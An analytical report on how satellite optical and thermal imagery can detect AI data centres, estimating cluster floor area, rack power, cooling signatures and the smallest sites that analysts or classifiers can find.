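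Owners publish floor and land areas less often than power. Crusoe puts the Abilene site at about 4 million square feet (370,000 square metres) in eight buildings. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists one of them as a single-storey data centre of 45,000 square metres, about the area of six football pitches.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, a sister of the one near Atlanta, covers 315 acres (127 hectares) and has 1.2 million square feet of buildings, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Meta's main campus for Prometheus covers 740 acres and has 3.8 million square feet of tents and other buildings, according to measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, which uses Meta's figures. New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres, according to DataCenterNews'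 *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives the same area for a campus under construction in Shackelford County, Texas.

| Site | Floor area | Land | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 370,000 m² | — | 824 MW of IT power |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | 110,000 m² | 127 ha | 238 MW of IT power in county filings |
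| Prometheus, main Meta campus | 350,000 m² | 300 ha | Part of the 676 MW |
| New Carlisle | — | 490 ha | 2,200 MW planned |
| Stargate Shackelford County | — | 490 ha | 2,000 MW of facility power planned |

Dashes mark missing figures. The power figure for the Wisconsin site is doubtful. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* cites the filings for 194.4 MW at the main building and 43.2 MW at a second one, but gives 337.6 MW for the whole site, exactly 100 MW more than their sum. Epoch AI estimates 321 MW for a pair of Fairwater buildings near Atlanta, so the filings may understate the power Microsoft installed in Wisconsin.

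The New Carlisle and Shackelford County campuses are planned at a little over 4 MW per hectare. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would need about 2.5 hectares. But most of a big campus is open ground, roads and room to expand, and a smaller project could do without much of that. The Abilene building has about 33 MW of facility power per hectare of floor. At that density, a 10 MW building would cover about 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch.

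### From 42 kilowatts a rack to 230

*AI Sovereignty and National Power* describes a standard cabinet as holding four H100 servers, or 32 chips. At 1.32 kilowatts of server power per chip, the cabinet draws about 42 kilowatts, which air cooling can still handle.

Sources differ on how much power a GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 B200s, draws. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* gives up to 120 kilowatts. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kilowatts for the racks at Fairwater, and 1,360 kilowatts for each row of about ten. At Abilene, subtracting the network and other equipment from the site's 103 MW leaves 90 MW for 700 racks, or 129 kilowatts each.

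The densest Nvidia rack now shipping is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 next-generation Rubin chips. Nvidia was shipping it in 2026 as it moved into full production. Hashrate Index lists two power settings, about 190 and 230 kilowatts, and *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, gives a similar range. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned racks of up to 600 kilowatts for the second half of 2027.

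Chips constantly exchange results during training, and longer cables slow the exchange. Placing racks close together keeps the cables short, and saving floor space is mostly a side effect. Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys to shorten the cables further, since racks can then be placed above and below one another as well as side by side.

### Why dense racks need liquid

In an air-cooled server, fans blow air over metal fins attached to the chips. The air can absorb only so much heat before it is too hot to cool the next component. If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through, a 42-kilowatt rack needs about 2.3 cubic metres of it every second. That air would enter the front of a rack 60 centimetres wide and two metres tall at about 7 km/h, a light breeze. The air would have to move at 22 km/h for a 130-kilowatt rack and 38 km/h for a 230-kilowatt rack, through spaces crowded with cables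 and circuit boards.

Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so a flow of three litres a second, warming by 10 °C, removes 130 kilowatts through a pipe a few centimetres wide. In direct liquid cooling, the liquid runs through a metal plate pressed against each chip. Pumps then move the heat out of the hall, usually through a heat exchanger and a second water loop. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the hot water goes to equipment on either side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 metres) across, blow the heat into the open air. The water then returns to the hall. Microsoft's Atlanta site uses a similar closed loop, and its first fill took as much water as 20 homes use in a year.

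*AI Sovereignty and National Power* treats liquid cooling as necessary above 100 kilowatts per rack and gives a range of 75 to 175 kilowatts for direct-to-chip cooling. The upper limit is already out of date, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks use this method at up to 230 kilowatts. Earlier Nvidia racks still used fans to cool some parts. Vera Rubin is the first Nvidia system cooled entirely by liquid, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

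### The floor area of 10,000 H100e

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can still find a cluster as small as 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding it. The floor area of such a cluster is the number of chips divided by the number per rack, multiplied by the floor area each rack needs. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* allows 16 square feet (1.5 square metres) per rack and assumes that racks occupy 64% of the hall, which works out to 2.3 square metres of hall per rack.

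The Rubin column is based on plans for sites that are not yet running. Epoch AI's figures for one site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, imply about 8.8 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that two new buildings in Abilene will have 672 MW of IT power for 1.48 million H100e, or 0.45 kW per H100e.

| 10,000 H100e | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 3,950 | 1,130 |
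| Racks | 313 | 55 | 16 |
| Hall area | 730 m² | 130 m² | 37 m² |
| IT power | 15 MW | 8.3 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Facility power | 18–21 MW | 10–12 MW | 5–6 MW |

Moving from the H100 to the B200 shrinks the hall by a factor of nearly six but cuts power by just under half. With Rubin, the hall is a twentieth of its H100 size, while power is still about a third of the H100 level.

These areas are much too small for a real data centre. The same rule of thumb assumes the hall takes up 65% of the building, so 700 racks should fit in a building of about 2,500 square metres, but the actual building at Abilene has 45,000 square metres. The rest of the floor space presumably goes to corridors, power equipment, pumps, storage and network racks, and perhaps room for later upgrades.

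*AI Sovereignty and National Power* came closer when it estimated the floor area of the first two Abilene buildings, but only because two mistakes partly cancelled out. It assumed 7,959 cabinets of H100s, nearly six times the 1,400 racks of B200s that provide the same computing speed, but it allowed too little floor area for each one. Its estimate was 29,000 square metres, and the buildings have 91,000.

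Real buildings are a better guide. At Abilene's density, 10,000 H100e take about 3,500 square metres of building. Crusoe (2026) designed the two new buildings next door for 336 MW of IT power each, compared with 103 MW for each of the first eight. If the new buildings have about the same floor area as the old ones, 10,000 H100e on Rubin chips would take about 600 square metres, a several-fold reduction in one generation. An owner who cared only about saving space, and didn't need room for a huge campus's equipment, could probably use less, though the rule of thumb's 37 square metres leaves room only for racks.

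### More of the site is outside the hall

Equipment that supplies power or removes heat shrinks less than the racks do, because its size depends on how many megawatts the cluster draws. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers that could support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need about nine of these chillers if it used H100s, five if it used B200s and three if it used Rubin chips. The number of racks would fall from 313 with H100s to 16 with Rubin chips.

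Cooling equipment takes up a large share of the space at Fairwater Wisconsin. The main hall has 51,000 square metres of floor on two storeys, so it covers roughly 25,000 square metres of ground. A separate building for chillers and pumps has another 24,000 square metres of floor. The 172 fans outside these buildings need at least 6,400 square metres, even if they stand edge to edge.

Power equipment takes up more ground. Abilene has two substations, one for 200 MW and one for 1,000 MW, and its own gas turbines. At Colossus 1, Cleanview counted 12 turbines in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW, and 119 large battery units. Colossus 2 had no utility supply when Cleanview examined it, and draws its power from turbines on the site of an old power station across the state border in Mississippi.

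The computers can also go into an existing building. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, and Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes how quickly xAI installed dense clusters inside old industrial buildings. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that older data centres designed for lower densities can't run the new racks without being rebuilt. In either case, most of the new work is in the power supply and cooling, so a search for big new buildings could miss a site that a search for new chillers and transformers would find.

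Some of this equipment is optional, however. Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply and left out backup generators for the AI chips. A training run can tolerate a power cut better than a bank can, because developers save copies of the model during training and can restart from the last one. Vera Rubin racks accept cooling water as warm as 45 °C, and in most climates outdoor air can cool water to that temperature without a chiller. A site without chillers would still need fans and radiators to release the heat, but it would use less electricity for cooling.

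New Carlisle is the biggest exception, with over 1,000 MW of IT power and no external cooling plant, because Amazon cools the chips with air drawn directly through the buildings. This takes more floor space and more buildings. Amazon has spread the load over 18 buildings, with an average of 58 MW per building, compared with 103 MW at Abilene and 159 MW at Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks get denser.

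## The smallest data centre that optical imagery can find

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so their pictures show nothing under a roof. An analyst has to recognise an AI data centre by the equipment outside it. The smallest site an analyst can find depends on how sharp the pictures are and whether this equipment looks different from the equipment around ordinary buildings.

### What analysts look for

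The hard part of finding a large data centre in optical imagery is telling it apart from other large buildings. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes data centres as industrial buildings of one or two storeys, about the size of warehouses. Large warehouse halls are fairly easy to detect even in free Sentinel-2 images, according to *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026), though simple methods may confuse their roofs with the pavement around them.

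Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which lowers the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

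| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Bare ground, then a large pale rectangle | 10 m |
| Substation | Grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain, narrow boxes beside the hall | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Large blocks, each with a few wide fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer |

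Pixel size is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A Sentinel-2 pixel is 10 metres wide, so a building of 2,000 square metres, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider enough for 10 MW, fills about 20 pixels. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across fills only a quarter of one pixel, too little to be visible. With 50 cm pixels, the same fan is 11 pixels wide and easy to recognise. A chiller fan one metre across would be two pixels wide at 50 cm and a little over three at 30 cm, which is about the width at which an analyst can start to count fans.

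None of the three features is always visible. Substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors, and in China they are often under a roof, though the cables still run outside. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has no backup generators for its AI chips, and Amazon's New Carlisle site has no external cooling plant. A search that required all three features would miss these two sites, which are among the largest AI data centres in the world.

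### Cheap images show building work, sharp ones show what it is for

Sentinel-2 is most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024. Pictures from that month show two fenced construction yards and some storage units. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October, the day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, shows the outline of the site and a dark line, which sharper pictures later showed was the start of a road. These early images did not show that the project was a data centre.

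Once the purpose was known, the images were a good way to check the company's claims. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August, unless Khazna meant something else by the phrase. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show how the rows of racks will be laid out, so old images can help an inspector who suspects a finished building.

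New construction is also visible as lost vegetation. Milan Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* identifies a clear construction date in Sentinel-2 data for 19 large American sites, but only 14 of them had lost much vegetation. This method also starts from known addresses, and it would find nothing at a site like Colossus 1, where xAI moved its chips into an existing factory.

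Sharper images cost more and cover less ground. Vantor, which sells some of the sharpest commercial images, has ten satellites that can return to a chosen spot up to 15 times a day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, but can't cover the globe as its competitor Planet does with hundreds of satellites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $140 million, and at $300 it would cost nearly $3 billion. A government could easily afford the first figure, and the second if it cared enough, and it could save most of the money by skipping deserts and mountains. A volunteer could afford neither, so public searches are a poor guide to what a determined state could find with the same satellites.

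### Estimating power by counting fans

Once analysts have found a site, they need to know how large it is. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the group focuses on cooling because it is a useful clue to a site's power, which the group can then use to estimate computing speed and cost.

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat one unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The IT power of the site then follows:

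*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity should be somewhat higher than the IT power.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these figures, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW. The two results differ by less than 1%.

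That is impressive for a calculation from a photograph, but it tests only part of the method. The rule of thumb assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower, and the heat removed would differ if the temperature drop did. Inferring computing power from cooling capacity is a larger problem. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each building at Omaha at 79 MW. If the seven towers serve one building, they can remove more than twice the heat that its computers give off, and an analyst with only the fan count would have greatly overestimated the computing power. Google may have installed spares or left room for denser chips.

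Epoch AI's model almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where Epoch AI knows it. Where other estimates were available, such as ones based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of them. The errors were larger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the error at a new site could easily be larger too. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the announced capacity was 300 MW.

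The worst published error came from mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to the fans at Fairwater Wisconsin and estimated 1,500 MW, about six times the 238 MW in the county filings. A cooling tower removes much more heat per fan because it evaporates water, while an air-cooled condenser only warms the air that passes through it. The filings work out at about 1.4 MW for each of Fairwater's 172 fans, compared with 15 MW of capacity per fan at Omaha, although the fans are about the same size.

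Epoch AI noticed the error because 1,500 MW was absurdly high for a building of that size. The opposite error, mistaking cooling towers for dry units, might be harder to notice. It would make a large site look small, and a search that ignored everything under 10 MW might discard it.

The model doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard buildings, like those at New Carlisle, although each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI can recognise these buildings because they resemble others that Amazon has built, but it has to work out their power from documents or by counting buildings.

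### Why cooling stops being distinctive below 10 MW

Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling may be the key to distinguishing data centres from other industrial buildings. This works only if the cooling equipment looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2018 survey of American commercial buildings by the Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, to show how this equipment becomes ordinary as a site shrinks.

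| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Array of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

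A 10 MW cluster can fit into 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have a cooling tower. Large arrays of towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, so sites that need less cooling rarely have them. At 1 MW, standard designs from Vertiv and Schneider Electric use air-cooled chillers like those beside many ordinary buildings. At 0.1 MW, a container with two to six cooling units inside needs only ordinary condensers outside.

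The percentages support the last step much better than the first. In a region of 100,000 buildings, about 43,000 would have packaged air conditioning, so finding a 0.1 MW cluster this way is hopeless. But only about 3,000 would have a central chiller, roughly as many as would have a cooling tower if most of the buildings were small. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a tower on a small building as suspicious and a chiller as unremarkable, although the two are about equally rare in the survey.

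In a sharp image, an analyst can tell a 10 MW cluster from an office by the size of its cooling equipment. The cluster's cooling towers stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the small rooftop towers on some offices. A single chiller beside a medium-sized building looks normal because a building that size could plausibly need one.

A 10 MW site could use five or six air-cooled chillers like those at Colossus 2 instead of cooling towers. That is a lot of cooling for a building of 2,000 square metres, but a big hospital might have as many. A 1 MW site would need only one. Somewhere between six chillers and one, the equipment stops being evidence of a data centre, though probably gradually.

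Denser chips make a data centre slightly easier to spot this way, because they put the same megawatts into a smaller building and the cooling looks even more out of proportion. Comparing the cooling with the building's size fails if the cluster occupies only part of a larger building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centres are often in existing commercial or industrial buildings and may show none of the usual features. Nearly half of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

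### The classifier behind the 10 MW figure

The only open research behind Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100e is Joshua Clymer's 2025 study of a data-centre classifier, which is software that sorts images into data centres and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below 10 MW. The sample had only four of these smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

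The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, so software with a true limit of 4 MW would have produced the same result as software with a limit of 9 MW. The real limit for Clymer's software could be well below the round figure of 10 MW.

Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that finds 30% of sites this size would miss all four about a quarter of the time, and one that finds half would miss all four about 6% of the time. The explanation based on cooling equipment makes failure at 1 MW believable, and the test results are consistent with it, but they are weak evidence on their own.

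Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW their sample included or how often the software raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because software that labelled every building a data centre would also find every site above 10 MW. They limit their result to sites that nobody has tried to hide.

In a larger test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) trained seven AI models to sort 18,756 free Sentinel images of infrastructure from around the world by type. Each image covered a square 600 metres wide. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centres, compared with 85.3% for airports. F1 combines the share of real data centres that the model found with the share of its "data centre" labels that were right. Data centres were among the easier kinds of infrastructure to recognise, even with pixels 10 metres wide.

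Substations did much worse, with best scores of 38.8% for those on the high-voltage transmission network and 33.0% for those on local distribution networks. The models had to tell the two types apart, and the labels, from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, were often unclear, so the low scores do not show that substations are invisible at 10-metre resolution. When the lead author checked facilities in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, only 42% of the substations had an unambiguous type.

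The 77.6% score measures how well the models sorted images into categories, not how well they could search for data centres. Every image was centred on a facility that somebody had already mapped, and the other categories were things like airports, railway stations and solar farms. The models never had to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory, the confusion that worries most analysts, but nearly all the images in a real search would show ordinary buildings of that kind.

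A shortage of training images may not be a major obstacle to detecting data centres automatically, at least for sites large enough to show up at 10-metre resolution. The Federation of American Scientists calls automatic detection mostly conceptual so far, partly because it would need many training images. But when Guthrie and colleagues gave the best model only 30% of the training images, its average score across all types fell by 9%. That model had first learned from ordinary photographs on the web, not from satellite pictures.

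### What a real search finds

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public evidence on how this works in practice. It had grown to 75 sites by 4 August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. In the year or so to 3 December, Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing power rose from 15% to 46%, even though the stock of chips was also growing fast. Evidently, many of the sites missing in 2025 could be found, but Epoch AI hadn't got to them yet.

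For the same reason, 46% isn't a detection rate. Epoch AI prioritises large sites, uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It never looked for much of the remaining 54%. If the missing computing power is as energy-efficient as the catalogued computing power, it uses about 18,000 MW of IT power. That figure falls to 4,000 MW if the true coverage is 79% and rises to 37,000 MW if it is 30%. Almost all of the missing computing power presumably belongs to companies that have no reason to hide it.

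The sites in the catalogue are also very big, averaging about 160 MW of IT power, though Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator.

Most discoveries began with a lead, such as a *New York Times* report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts then searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to Amazon's in Indiana. They knew which county to search, who owned the data centres, and what the owner's buildings look like. Someone searching a large country for an undeclared cluster would know none of this.

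The search in New Albany, Ohio, came closer to discovery by image alone. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, the analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites that weren't in their catalogue, though they were searching a business park where data centres cluster. The search shows that a trained person can recognise these sites on sight, but not how many such people it would take to look at everything.

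The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. It considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale sites (at least 50 to 100 MW, by its definition) without already knowing where they are, because the buildings may look too generic. An experienced analyst based this judgement on two well-documented sites, Ajman and Colossus 1, not on a trial search. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite annotations, so the two sources are not fully independent.

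Confirmation worked very well at both sites. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation looked about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later announced that figure. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15, and satellite images from October showed 12.

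The optical detection floor therefore depends mostly on what the searcher already knows. If the searcher has sharp images and a suspected address, and the site is purpose-built and undisguised, 10 MW is a reasonable figure, though the gap in Clymer's sample means the floor could be lower. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a floor for searching a whole country without leads. Epoch AI had difficulty finding sites under 100 MW, so 100 MW is a safer working assumption for such a search than 10 MW, though a state with its own satellites and enough analysts would probably find smaller sites. Optical imagery fails as a way to search for 1 MW sites under all these conditions, but it could still help to check a tip.

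Even a perfect search would return many innocent sites, because optical images don't show what the computers are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW in 2023, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list that long in a year or two if governments let them in. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

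## The smallest heat source that thermal sensors can find

Optical images show a data centre's cooling equipment but seldom whether it is running. Thermal cameras can sometimes show whether it is running, by day or night, because they record infrared radiation, and warm surfaces give off more of it than cool ones. A 10 MW data centre gives off as much heat as 10 MW of electric heaters.

But most of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, which satellites barely detect. Thermal satellites observe the ground using wavelengths that pass through clear air, and air emits very little radiation at the wavelengths it lets through. The satellite therefore measures the temperature of roofs, fans and pavement, which the escaping heat warms only slightly.

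### How much a site warms one pixel

A surface at about 27 °C radiates roughly 6.1 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. Averaged over one pixel, the warming that a satellite sees is therefore:

*Temperature rise = radiated share × power ÷ (pixel area × 6.1 W/m² per °C)*

Landsat, an American satellite programme, measures surface temperature at 100 metres per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of how building materials heat cities. Suppose a 10 MW site fits inside one pixel and releases 1% of its heat as infrared radiation. That 100 kW, spread over the pixel's 10,000 square metres, would warm it by about 1.6 °C. Under the same assumption, a 1 MW site would warm it by about 0.16 °C. These figures are illustrative because the 1% is assumed.

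NASA's specification for the thermal sensor on Landsat 8 allowed noise of up to 0.4 °C. At that noise level, the 10 MW site would stand out but the 1 MW site would not.

Differences between ordinary roofs are a bigger problem. Midday sun delivers around 800 watts per square metre, so a roof that absorbs five percentage points more of it than its neighbour takes in an extra 40 watts per square metre. Even if the wind carries most of this away, the darker roof could easily be 2 °C warmer, which is more than the signal from the 10 MW site. Night images avoid the sun, and comparing a building with its own past removes differences that never change. Clouds still interfere with the measurements. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that over a cloudy place a satellite measures the top of the cloud, while thin cloud makes the ground seem cooler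 than it is.

The assumed 1% is also probably too high. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled condensers blow out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than their surroundings. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, each fan removes about 1.4 MW of heat through an opening of 28 square metres. If the fan and its grille are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they radiate an extra 1.7 kW, or 0.12% of the heat that passes through them. Transformers and warm roofs also radiate heat, so the share for a whole site may be between 0.12% and 1%.

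The table gives the warming of the hottest pixel for both shares and three pixel sizes, if the fans stand close together.

| Site | 100 m pixel, 1% radiated | 100 m pixel, 0.12% | 20 m pixel, 0.12% | 3.5 m pixel, 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1.6 °C | 0.2 °C | 5 °C | 10 °C |
| 1 MW | 0.16 °C | 0.02 °C | 0.5 °C | Up to 10 °C |
| 0.1 MW | 0.02 °C | 0.002 °C | 0.05 °C | 1.7 °C |

A site's average warming depends on its power per hectare rather than its total power. The largest American campuses draw about 4 MW per hectare, and a Landsat pixel covers one hectare. At a radiated share of 1%, such a campus would be about 0.7 °C warmer on average, whether it drew 100 MW or 1,000 MW. Some pixels would be warmer because owners group their cooling equipment. The 172 fans at Fairwater Wisconsin stand on two sides of a large building, so their warming is spread over several Landsat pixels. If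 they all stood inside one pixel, they would warm it by about 5 °C.

### The dispute over heat islands

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, March 2026) seemed to show that data centres warm the ground far more than this. It used 20 years of satellite temperature data, with 500-metre pixels, to study 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. It compared the temperature around each site once it started operating with the average for the years before. The ground was 2.07 °C warmer on average, and 9.1 °C warmer in the most extreme case. The study found warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away, and some effect out to 10 km.

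If this were right, detection would be easy. Each data centre would sit in the middle of a warm patch up to 20 km wide, and free images with very coarse pixels would reveal it.

The sites' waste heat is too small to explain this warming, though. According to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), a critique from the Uptime Institute, most of the sites were only about 10 to 20 MW. By the formula above, if all the ground within 4.5 km of a site were 1 °C warmer, it would radiate about 390 MW more, which is 20 to 40 times the total heat from a site of this size. Judge adds that owners switch on their servers gradually, so waste heat can't explain a sudden jump when a site opens, and that concrete roofs and car parks could account for the warming.

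The results are also suspiciously uniform. The smallest rise at any site was 0.3 °C, but with thousands of sites, ordinary weather should have made at least a few cooler than in previous years. Marinoni and colleagues tried to filter out the effects of seasons and other human activity, but they had no comparison group of similar places without a data centre.

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study by Jiawei Jing and colleagues, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November. They used 13 years of thermal images to compare 12 data centres near Tokyo with control sites. By day, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data centre opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to see, the temperature change directly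 over the buildings was negligible. Clusters of data centres several kilometres across warmed by less than 0.3 °C. Jing and colleagues calculated that the warming reported in the earlier study would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

At the sites in dry and continental climates, the ground did get warmer at night. But the warming began during construction, before anyone had installed a server, and it matched the warming around new warehouses.

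A dozen sites in one Japanese district is a small sample, and a dark roof on pale desert might well warm the ground by day. Still, both studies suggest that a building's materials matter more than its contents in coarse thermal images. A search for warm patches would flag warehouses and car parks, and could miss a data centre whose white roof looked cool.

### Sensors sharp enough to see one cooling unit

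With a sharper camera, a single cooling unit can fill a pixel. HotSat-1, a satellite built for the British company SatVu, worked from June to December 2023. The European Space Agency's page *About HotSat-1* gives it a pixel size of 3.5 metres and a sensitivity of about 2 °C. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, less than half the opening of a Fairwater fan. A fan 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would produce a signal about five times the sensitivity limit.

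A 1 MW site cooled in the same way needs about 20 square metres of fan openings, so it should also be visible if the fans stand together. At 0.1 MW, the openings cover about 2 square metres, a sixth of a pixel, and the 1.7 °C signal is slightly below the detection limit. The satellite's thermal resolution therefore seems good enough to detect sites of around 1 MW, and perhaps a few hundred kilowatts. Cooling towers would be harder to see because evaporation keeps their surfaces cooler.

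In December 2025, SatVu published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said that it showed heat from chillers and transformers clearly enough to distinguish the active parts of the site from the dormant ones (SatVu, 2025). The company didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW mine in Rockdale. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed.

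The demonstration is believable, because a running chiller should be visible at this resolution. But it is weak evidence that the camera could find small or unknown sites, because SatVu knew where to point it and the mine may be 70 times the size of a 10 MW cluster. The announcement includes no temperatures and no comparison of the image with records of which machines were running. A thermal camera can't see through a roof, so an analyst has to infer what is happening inside from measurements of the building's exterior, although a SatVu executive told Payload that the images let people see "what is happening underneath the structure".

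WMO's *HotSat Imager*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database of instruments, lists cloud, infrequent coverage and sunlight as limits on the camera's measurements of land temperature, and rates it only "fair" for that purpose. The promise of round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather" in SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) therefore needs some discounting. Sunlight interferes because the camera works at shorter infrared wavelengths than Landsat's thermal sensor, and surfaces reflect some of the sun's radiation at those wavelengths, so night images are better evidence. HotSat-2, which went into orbit on 30 March 2026, crosses the equator around noon according to WMO's *HOTSAT-2*, so it should pass over the other side of the Earth around midnight.

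### Checking an address and searching a country

So far, thermal images have worked best for showing whether a site that analysts already know about is operating. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a Stanford project that used them to help establish that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 photographed a known Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil.

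Searching is much slower. HotSat-1 could take 200 images a day, each covering about 16 square kilometres, or 3,200 square kilometres in total. At that rate, one satellite would need more than eight years to cover China once, even with no clouds. The seven satellites that SatVu plans would need about 14 months. In practice, HotSat-1 took far fewer than 200 images a day. ESA lists only 438 images in its whole archive, covering at most 7,000 square kilometres, less than half the area of the municipality of Beijing.

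Analysts also have to review the images. Stanford HAI says one analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of imagery a day, so a single satellite working at full capacity would need 32 analysts. Software could do much of this work, but few sharp thermal images of data centres exist to train it on.

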